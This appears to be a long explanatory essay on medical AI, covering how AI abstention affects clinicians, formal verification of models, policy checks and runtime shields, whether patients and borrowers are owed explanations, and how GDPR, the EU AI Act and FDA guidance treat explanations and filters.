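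Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They seem to have expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to wrongly switch to the other answer.

This is good evidence that the choice of withheld cases can change human accuracy, but it does not show that learning to defer would make radiologists worse. If 3% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the system withholds its answer on 45% of those, they will make up about 14% of the withheld cases. The radiologist would then see a more even mix of X-rays with and without a collapsed lung than in ordinary work.

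### Would training or different wording help?

Clinicians in the respiratory failure trial who would see abstentions had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatment, so a single explanation at the start is probably not enough training.

Experience with decision support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatment was two percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so something other than experience could explain it.

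The trial tested only one wording. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of a research assistant that says "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. Some found this useful and trusted the assistant more, while one said they would go to Google instead. Another suggested the gentler phrase "I am still learning about this". That might annoy people less, but it would not tell a doctor what to do about a missing pneumonia score. A notice such as "Pneumonia has not been ruled out. Please assess it separately." would correct the suspected misreading, but it would need its own trial because it could lead doctors to prescribe more unneeded antibiotics. A hospital could instead ask doctors to judge all three diseases before they see any scores, which should make it harder to overlook one.

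Abstention can also change how people respond when the AI does give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using eight personal finance decisions and an AI whose advice was always sound. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions. The researchers then compared how often the 455 participants changed their answer to follow the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

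| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among the less expert participants was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to relief from repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment. Such a rise would be useful in medicine, where doctors often reject good advice, but the experts in this study were members of the public who rated their own financial skills highly. Participants whose AI never abstained received two recommendations in place of the abstentions, each to choose an option that was sometimes no better than the one they had already picked. That pointless advice may have led some of them to stop listening, in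 which case the experiment overstates the effect of abstaining alone.

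## Can formal verification replace explanations or filters?

Confidence thresholds, AI judges and conformal sets all have error rates, which developers estimate from samples of past cases. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a system follows a precisely stated rule, called the specification. For example, a proof that a system never orders more than a certain dose covers every order it could place.

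Researchers apply the idea to four different things.

| Subject of the proof | Example |
|---|---|
| A model | Slight changes to this X-ray never change the diagnosis |
| One output | This answer follows from the hospital's prescribing policy |
| An action | The pump never gives a dose that leads to dangerously low blood sugar |
| An explanation | These two facts alone force the model's answer |

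### Proving that small changes don't matter

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns robustness. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if all nearby inputs get the same answer:

for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for each *i*, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

For an X-ray, this means changing any or all of the pixels by up to ε leaves the diagnosis the same. There are too many altered X-rays to try one by one, so a verifier calculates limits on the output that hold for the whole range of inputs.

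Suppose a tiny network scores pneumonia from a thermometer reading that may be wrong by up to one degree. If *t* is the error, the score is 55 − 4·max(0, *t*) − 4·max(0, −*t*), and any score above 50 counts as a positive diagnosis. The two max terms are units that output zero or a positive number, and many networks consist largely of such units. Each unit here lies between 0 and 1, so the score must be at least 55 − 4 − 4 = 47. This bound is below the cut-off, so it doesn't show whether the diagnosis can change. But the two units can never both be positive, so the verifier considers *t* ≥ 0 and *t* < 0 separately. In each case one unit is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the score is at least 51 and the error cannot change the diagnosis.

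The best tools use tighter limits than these, but they also rely on splitting, and each split can double the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows the size of the networks these tools can handle. The largest had 138 million parameters, or learned numbers, and most had fewer than 10 million. One set of questions involved two transformers, the type of network behind language models, which their designers had simplified to make verification easier. Each had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions.

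The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. On six image classifiers trained specifically to make robustness provable, it left 5% of 60,000 questions undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 14% for one of the classifiers. Such training also reduces accuracy. On small photographs in ten categories, the two classifiers trained for the largest ε were right about 57% of the time, and the tool could prove that the answer was both right and robust for only about 35% of all the pictures.

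Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such verdict. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

A proof that a model is robust is little evidence that its diagnoses are right. A model that gave every patient a pneumonia score of 78 would be robust. For the 82-year-old, it would be more useful to prove that age has little effect on the score. That property is easy to state if age is a number in a table, but not if the model infers age from the pixels of an X-ray.

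Verifying text raises a similar difficulty. One set of questions in the competition came partly from work on harmful medical advice by chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier tries to prove that the class stays the same throughout a box containing several rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers the small classifier and the rewordings inside the box, but a patient may ask the same question in words that fall outside the box.

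### Checking one answer against a policy

Proving something about a single answer is easier, because the verifier doesn't have to analyse the model that wrote it. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, which its researchers An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates a written policy into logical rules, which people can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same vocabulary. A solver, software that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks the answer against the rules. The answer is proved if it must be true given the rules and the stated facts, contradicted if it must be false, and undecided otherwise.

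Consider a rule about metformin, a common diabetes drug. In patients with poor kidney function it can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA (2016) therefore rules it out when a patient's eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter, is below 30 millilitres a minute (adjusted for body size). A developer could write this as two statements:

kidney limit applies ↔ eGFR < 30

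kidney limit applies → no metformin

The table shows how a solver would treat three answers.

| Answer | Translation | Verdict | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her eGFR is 24. Start metformin." | eGFR = 24; metformin | Contradicted | Her eGFR is 24 |
| "His kidneys filter 41 ml a minute, so the kidney limit doesn't apply." | eGFR = 41; limit does not apply | Proved | His eGFR is 23 |
| "His eGFR is 33. Continue metformin." | eGFR = 33; metformin | Undecided | He has acute heart failure and low oxygen |

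The software works as intended in the woman's case. Her eGFR of 24 leads to "no metformin" under two rules. This contradicts the answer, so the software can block it and display both rules.

In the next case, the proof is valid but the patient is in danger. He is 60, weighs 110 kg and has a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL. The formula that the filter used for the 82-year-old gives (140 − 60) × 110 ÷ (72 × 3.0), or about 41. But that formula estimates a different measure of kidney function from eGFR. The standard eGFR formula, which does not use weight, gives 23. Both results are in millilitres a minute, so a language model could easily enter 41 as the eGFR. The solver would then correctly prove that the limit does not apply to a patient with an eGFR of 41.

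Suppose the last patient, the breathless 82-year-old whose creatinine of 2.0 corresponds to an eGFR of about 33, already takes metformin. Salix's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the label for one brand, lists acute heart failure with low oxygen as a risk factor for lactic acidosis, but the two rules cover only kidneys. The advice to continue metformin doesn't contradict the rules, but they don't prove it either. It will reach the doctor if the filter blocks only answers that contradict the rules. If the filter instead passes only what it can prove, it will block this advice along with every correct prescription for metformin, because neither rule establishes when the drug is safe.

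AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that a "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the software could translate. In its example, a student says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The software might approve this if the policy has no variable for fake notes, although it would probably list the phrase as untranslated.

### How accurate are these checks?

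Solvers are good at combining rules. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to enter a park in low season, under a policy with discounts, fees, tax and credits. Two Claude models accepted the answer that this was not enough money. The solver's counterexample pointed to buying 15 credits at a reduced price first, which brings the total to just under $35.34.

Amazon claims that its service exceeds 99% "soundness", which it defines as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The company's researchers tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary AI judge.

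| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic check, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| Logic check, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |

The strictest version wrongly approved only ten answers in 1,689 decisions, but it approved only 179 in all, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. The AI judge approved nearly four times as many right answers, and its approvals were only slightly less likely to be right, a difference that could be due to chance. For anyone who sees an answer marked "valid", the share of approvals that are right should matter most. An and colleagues argue that a company running a chatbot cares more about how often a request leads to a wrongful approval, and that answers that aren't approved can be revised or sent to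 a person. Their test used rules that nobody had corrected, and the researchers made the wrong answers by altering right ones, so those answers may not resemble a chatbot's real mistakes.

Correcting the rules seems to help. In a small test with an airline's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of right answers the service approved from 25% to 45.5%, and it approved none of the 18 wrong answers. But a checker that approves one in ten wrong answers would still approve none of 18 about 15% of the time. The people correcting the rules had also already used some of the test questions.

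Medical guidelines are harder to translate than refund policies. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, had language models translate 12 Chinese guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs into 565 logical rules. An expert in medicine and data science judged 80.1% correct. More than half the errors involved lost context. For example, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could become a rule for all patients. Another 14 rules had distorted conditions, including missing exclusions and reversed inequalities. A reversed inequality in the metformin rule would allow the drug for patients with failing kidneys and forbid it for those with healthy ones.

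The patient's record also needs translating. The system in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) uses a language model to turn British guidelines into rules and a description of the patient into facts. An error in either translation can produce a valid proof based on a wrong rule or wrong facts about the patient.

Developers can look for translation errors by comparing several attempts, as Amazon does. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then using a solver to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Disagreement is a useful warning in both methods, but they can miss an error if models misread an ambiguous sentence the same way each time. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a stricter test, which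 certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to a reading that separate language-analysis software derives from the sentence. The certificate is reliable only if the software derives only legitimate readings.

High scores on translation benchmarks may not carry over to real rules. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of sentences, but its developers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. When they turned to driving law, the main obstacle was the logical vocabulary, which lacked terms for what the law described.

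### Shields that replace unsafe actions

Some AI systems act directly, for example by placing drug orders or controlling a pump. A runtime shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden action with a safe one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also describes shields that work earlier, by limiting which actions the system can choose.

A simple rule can block a dose above a limit, but a shield that guarantees safety also has to account for later effects. An hour after a large dose of insulin, a patient's blood sugar may be normal, but the body may contain so much insulin that blood sugar will fall dangerously low whatever the pump does next. To prevent this, engineers start with a model of how each action changes the patient's condition. Software marks the dangerous states, then marks every state from which no action is sure to avoid a marked one, and repeats the second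 step until it finds no more. The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. As long as the patient starts in an unmarked state, at least one such action always exists.

The guarantee applies to the modelled patient, so it no longer holds if an infection changes how a real patient responds to insulin. *SiLR* (2026) points out that shields of this kind, which date from 2018, also assume a fixed set of actions and need either a safe fallback or a way to predict what each action will do. A pump meets these conditions better than a language model that can write any advice. There may also be no safe fallback, as with the 82-year-old, for whom withholding treatment is itself dangerous. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that stricter rules can also block harmless but unusual actions.

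Unlike most output filters, though, shields can catch some omissions. *MENTOR* (2026) compares shields for language models that use software tools, including some that record unfinished duties and don't let the model end a task until it has completed them. The FDA's metformin advice includes such a duty. Certain patients must stop the drug for scans that use an iodine-based dye, and a doctor should recheck their kidney function 48 hours later. A shield could keep the task open until somebody orders the test. It would add the 82-year-old's missing diuretic only if its rules required one for heart failure and his record showed that condition.

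### Explanations with a guarantee

Verification can also produce explanations that are certain to be faithful. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) defines an abductive explanation as a set of facts about a case that guarantee the model's output, whatever the other facts are. If model κ gives output *c* for a case *v*, the set *S* is sufficient when

for every case *x* with *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, κ(*x*) = *c*.

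The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any fact would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that could change the output if allowed to vary.

Suppose a model rejects metformin if a patient's eGFR is below 30, or if the patient has both acute heart failure and low oxygen. For a patient with all three problems, the rejection has two abductive explanations: low eGFR alone, and heart failure with low oxygen. Reversing the decision requires changing the eGFR and either the heart failure or the oxygen level, so the contrastive explanations are low eGFR with heart failure, and low eGFR with low oxygen. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one fact with every abductive one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this as a general relationship that software can use to derive either kind of explanation from the other.

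Abductive explanations identify redundant reasons, which removal tests can miss. Deleting heart failure from this patient's record would not change the decision, but the abductive explanations show that it is half of a second sufficient reason. If a biased model received age as a number and diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, "age 82" would completely explain the score and prove to the doctor that the man's lungs made no difference to it.

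To find an abductive explanation, software can start with all the facts and drop them one by one. After each removal, it uses a solver to check whether any values of the dropped facts could change the output, and if so it puts the last fact back. With 30 facts, this takes 30 queries. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) shows how to compute such explanations for any model that can be written as constraints for a solver. But each query is itself a verification problem, often harder than proving robustness, because the dropped facts can take any value instead of varying by at most ε.

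Guaranteed explanations therefore suit small models with meaningful inputs. For an X-ray, a sufficient set might contain thousands of scattered pixels, which would not help a doctor understand the decision. Unless someone excludes impossible combinations of patient characteristics, the solver also checks those, so an explanation may include facts that matter only in cases that never occur.

### Can people read the rules?

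A valid proof is only as useful as its specification, so someone who understands the subject has to check the rules. A single rule, such as "No metformin if eGFR is below 30", is much easier to understand than a heat map, and a doctor can look it up when a verdict cites it. Amazon's service can use fixed templates to display rules in plain English, which avoids adding a language model's mistakes. It also produces a report linking each rule to sentences in the source document.

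A whole policy is harder to read. One 274-page document yielded 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and An and colleagues acknowledge that complex rules become hard to inspect when they interact. Nobody needs to read the proof if a small, trusted program can check its steps. But a proof that a neural network is robust, which may consist of a huge number of inequalities, doesn't give a doctor a reason for the diagnosis.

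Rules that are correct in isolation can also conflict. After correcting their translations, Xie and Du used a solver to compare the rules and found 2,442 pairs that conflict only in patients with a particular combination of conditions. For example, a drug that protects a patient's kidneys may be dangerous if the same patient has low blood pressure. This matters for verification because, in standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If one rule requires a drug and another forbids it, a solver can "prove" any advice about a patient to whom both apply. Amazon's software therefore checks for contradictions before it marks an answer as valid.

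Finding such conflicts is itself a valuable use of logic. Xie and Du's system did this far better than GPT-5, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.30. But GPT-5 is now an old model, and the test probably favoured their system because the researchers built it from the system's own output, with corrections by clinicians.

Rules also go out of date. Until 2016, the FDA based metformin's kidney-function limits on creatinine alone. It then switched to eGFR and allowed the drug for more patients. A filter that still used the old rule would have kept rejecting, with valid proofs, prescriptions that the FDA now accepted.

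Other guidance is hard to write as a rule. When the eGFR of someone already taking metformin falls below 45, the FDA advises doctors to "assess the benefits and risks of continuing treatment". That applies to the 82-year-old, and it requires judgment that no threshold can supply. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that sets aside conditions its logical vocabulary cannot express faithfully, instead of forcing them into rules that are too broad. This is better than misstating the conditions, but a person or a model still has to decide what they mean for the patient.

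### Can anyone specify "harm to this patient"?

The most ambitious case for verification is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. They propose that an AI system should come with a model of the world it acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world. Society already demands high safety standards of critical infrastructure, and they argue that AI used in equally dangerous settings should meet standards at least as strict. Above a certain level of risk, developers would have to provide evidence that their systems are safe, instead of leaving others to find the failures.

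The argument for formal verification is strong where people agree on what counts as failure. A proof covers every combination of circumstances, including rare ones that tests can easily miss. A hospital, for example, would have good reason to demand a proof that an infusion pump cannot exceed its maximum rate.

Harm to a patient is much harder to define. It depends on what would have happened otherwise, how the patient weighs one risk against another, and facts that nobody has recorded. Clinicians who read the same advice often disagree about whether it is safe. A specification that forbids every dangerous action would rule out chemotherapy, and unless it also covers omissions, it would let a system ignore heart failure. The proof would also need a model of the world that reliably predicts how this patient's body will respond.

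Supporters can reply that a partial specification is worth having. A proven limit on doses prevents accidents even if it doesn't cover diagnosis, and writing precise rules can expose disagreements that vague wording had hidden. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that translating medical-device requirements into logic several times revealed ambiguities. Both points are sound, but they support using verification for selected rules alongside other safeguards. They don't show that verification can replace a doctor's judgment about the 82-year-old, or the explanation and filters meant to support that judgment.

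### Do better AI provers change this?

AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2026, and they are reducing the work that verification takes. For example, a two-person team used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the neural network competition, settling 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect verdicts on record.

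AI can also prove that checking software works as specified. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model reads a policy, writes a specification, and then writes a program to enforce it. The model also writes a proof that the program meets the specification, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, nobody has to trust the model's programming, but they still have to trust its reading of the policy, because the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the original text.

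A mathematical conjecture usually comes with a precise statement, so a checked proof settles it. In medicine, writing a precise statement is often the hardest part. Better AI will probably make fewer translation errors, notice more missing conditions and suggest rules that doctors have overlooked. For instance, it could spot that the metformin rule ignores low oxygen. But someone would still have to decide how low the oxygen must be before the drug's risks outweigh its benefits, and whether the same limit should apply to every patient.

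## Are people owed an explanation even when it does not improve the decision?

Formal proofs cover only rules that someone can state precisely, and explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. If explanations served only to improve decisions, a hospital could reasonably do without them and buy the most accurate system available. But many people feel that a bank should tell a customer why it refused her a loan, even if the refusal was correct. People disagree about whether that feeling justifies a legal requirement, and in which cases.

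### The case for testing instead

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not strictly require explanations for medical AI. They objected to software that explains a black box from the outside, for example with heat maps, but not to models that people can read. They argued that such explanations may not give the model's actual reasons and can change greatly when a few pixels change. Doctors would be left with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works.

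Requiring explanations could also rule out the most accurate models. Suppose a black box diagnoses 910 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the best model that software can explain well diagnoses 880. Under the requirement, 30 fewer patients would get a correct diagnosis, and most patients would probably prefer a correct diagnosis to an explanation. But the trade-off doesn't always exist, since one readable model for predicting strokes matched the most accurate alternatives.

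Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how well a system performs in the hands of its intended users, and to require clinical trials for at least some higher-risk systems. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. A doctor may know nothing about a drug's trials, but trusts it because regulators approved it and other experts use it. Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) attributes similar arguments to Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) and to London (2019). Doctors prescribe some drugs even though decades of research have not revealed how they work.

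Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reject this comparison in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users of complex tools need to know how those tools can fail. But radiographers learn this in training, without an explanation of how the machine produced each image. The example is a good reason to tell doctors where an AI is unreliable, which testing can establish.

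A better objection is that AI changes more than drugs do, since a model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary patients. They suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. If heat maps highlighted bones in pneumonia cases, for instance, a developer could investigate before the model reached any patients.

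The critics largely accept this use. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations are useful to developers, and Babic and colleagues think explanations can help researchers form hypotheses. The main disagreement is over whether the people who use a system, or are affected by its decisions, need an explanation of each case.

### What does the clinician need?

Holm argues that clinicians must be able to understand and justify the evidence they use because they are responsible for it. But a doctor is also responsible for prescribing a drug, and she can defend that choice by citing trials in similar patients. She could defend following an AI in the same way if it had been right for 93% of patients like hers. Responsibility therefore requires good evidence of reliability, but not necessarily an explanation of each output. Holm accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

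A doctor needs more when she disagrees with the AI. Suppose she suspects heart failure because the patient's BNP is high, and the AI gives heart failure a low score. If the model never received the BNP result, she has good reason to overrule the model. She could learn that from a list of the inputs, without an explanation of the calculation. If the model did receive the result, she needs to know why it counted for so little. She can't learn that from an overall accuracy figure, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead her.

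Cinà and colleagues also warn of a loss of control, in which clinicians merely carry out the instructions of systems they cannot question. They hope that clinicians who see explanations will notice and report failures, and expect this to work better with inputs that have a clear meaning, such as a patient's glucose level, than with pixels.

Unlike some others, this argument depends on explanations helping people catch mistakes. A doctor who reads an explanation and still approves the system's mistake has no more control than one who saw only the score. Hospitals can also exercise control in other ways, such as tracking patients' outcomes and switching off a system that performs badly, but these require evidence about the system as a whole.

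### What does the person affected need?

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because its records show a debt that she has already repaid. If the lender tells her that the debt caused the refusal, she can send proof of repayment. Learning only that the lender's model is right 95% of the time would not help her, because she could not tell whether her case was one of the mistakes. The explanation must give the real reason, because if the lender wrongly blamed her income, she would send payslips and probably be no better off.

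This is the strongest argument for explaining individual decisions, and it holds even if explanations don't make the lender more accurate overall. Even if most refusals are correct and few applicants appeal, an applicant can't know whether her own refusal was correct until she has seen the reason for it. The lender could instead have an employee reconsider every appeal from scratch, but applicants would still have to guess what evidence to send.

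Patients are usually in a different position, because they and their doctors both want an accurate diagnosis. Holm argues that patients still need explanations to make decisions with their doctors. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque AI advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. It lists the likely side effects, but her doctor cannot tell her why the AI ranked surgery above the alternatives.

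Her doctor could tell her some of what she needs to know without explaining how the model works, such as how likely the cancer is to return after each treatment and how accurate such predictions have been for similar women. She may also have priorities that are not in the AI's data. Holm rightly points out that no prediction, however accurate, can determine what a patient should value.

But if the AI predicts an unusually high risk for her, she will want to know why. Her doctor can check a stated medical reason, such as a genetic mutation, but only a faithful explanation can show whether the prediction reflects her cancer or an irrelevant detail in her record.

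Holm also answers the objection that explanations of black boxes are never completely accurate by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. This is a fair defence of simplification, but scientists know when the gas law fails, while a doctor usually doesn't know when a heat map is inaccurate. Holm acknowledges that explanations of AI have yet to meet the standard of well-tested scientific models.

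Even Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. If an AI used predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want a readable model with rules everyone could know in advance. They would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. Patients who miss out could then see which rule excluded them and argue that it was unjust, which they could not do with an accuracy figure alone.

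### Who is to blame when something goes wrong?

If the 82-year-old died after his doctor followed the wrong pneumonia score, an investigator would have to consider the roles of the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Babic and colleagues dispute the common argument that explanations would help trace the mistake. They argue that an imperfect account of a black box can obscure the cause, especially when a system has several components and each needs its own explanation.

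The investigator would learn more by testing the model than by reading the heat map the doctor saw. She could compare its results for older and younger patients, and run it again on altered versions of the man's record. She would need the original inputs, the exact version of the model and permission to run it. A hospital and its supplier could provide all three without showing doctors any explanations.

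Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to allow a system mainly needs to know how often it fails and for whom. Explanations may still suggest weaknesses to look for.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this restriction broadly, ruling that an automated credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

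In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU described what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

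The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so the company cannot simply send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

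The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The judges reasoned that people need this right because they can't properly contest a decision they don't understand, which also applies to the woman with the repaid debt. Evidence that a scoring model is accurate would not give them that understanding. But the right usually won't help a patient whose doctor considers an AI's advice before making the decision. A patient might argue that a doctor who almost always follows the AI "draws strongly" on it, but neither ruling settles this, since both concerned credit scores.

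Article 86 of the newer *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make with an AI's help. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the reasons for the AI's own score.

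Article 86 applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The list includes credit scoring and emergency triage, but not medical diagnosis in general. Article 86 would therefore cover a loan applicant, but it would probably not give the 82-year-old a right to learn how an AI influenced his diagnosis.

It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027.

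### What must hospitals and lenders receive?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not clearly require an explanation of every output.

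Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Explanations may help with some of these tasks, but the requirement is meant to give people control over the system.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. The core obligations did not change, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

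Systems already on the market when these rules start to apply are covered only if their designs later change significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

### Can the clinician review the basis?

Under American law, explanations help determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance, which is not legally binding, lists four criteria, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

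The first rules out software that analyses medical images or signals, so the Michigan model would be a device however well it explained its scores. The second limits exempt software to medical information, such as patients' records and clinical guidelines. The third requires the software to support a health professional's judgment rather than replace it, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

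Under the fourth criterion, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends telling her which inputs the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they used. It also recommends showing her relevant facts about the patient and identifying any missing data.

Most of this is evidence about the system, as Babic and colleagues would prefer, but the FDA also asks for some information about the individual case. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. The software fails the test partly because clinicians cannot see which information from the patient's record it uses or which variables most influenced its suggestions. They also lack details about the training and test data, so they cannot judge whether the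 results apply to their own patients.

Software for urgent decisions also fails, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA notes that time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, or to overlook something because the software left it out. A tool for acute respiratory failure could fail for this reason even if it used only written records.

The test depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to check this with users, but a good result would not show that clinicians actually catch mistakes. Software that fails the test remains a device, and the FDA can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval.

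### Could a filter alone comply?

The table shows what each rule asks for, and whether a developer could meet it with an output filter that gives no explanation.

| Rule | Explanation | Safety control | Filter alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | To the person affected | Human intervention on request, in many cases | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting outputs | None | No |
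| AI Act, Article 14 | As far as oversight needs it | Power to override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | To the person affected | None | No |
| FDA exemption | To the clinician | None | No |
| FDA device regulation | Not under this guidance | Safety and effectiveness | Possibly |

Even where a filter alone cannot satisfy the rules, it can still be useful. A lender, for example, could use one to send doubtful refusals to its staff, but would still owe an explanation to applicants the system refused automatically. A medical device developer could use a filter as part of its case that the product is safe, but would need evidence that the filter worked.

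A new EU ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, providers whose systems could foreseeably produce such material have needed adequate safeguards, and the European Parliament and Council list filtering among the options. A filter suits this purpose because the law forbids the output itself, and nobody needs an explanation of the image to contest it.

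In medicine, a filter that gives its reasons may qualify for the FDA's exemption. The agency's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, provided that clinicians can review the basis for them. A warning that clarithromycin is unsafe with simvastatin could meet that condition by linking to the current drug label. A filter that removed clarithromycin from the advice without comment would not let the doctor review the reason for removing it.

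## How do explanations and filters compare in use, and can they be combined?

Explanations and filters both take clinicians' time. An explanation takes time to read for every patient, including the majority for whom the AI is right. A filter that displays warnings interrupts less often, but when dangerous answers are rare, most of its warnings will be false, and clinicians may learn to dismiss them. A correct warning, such as one that clarithromycin is unsafe with simvastatin, protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it.

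### How often do clinicians override alerts?

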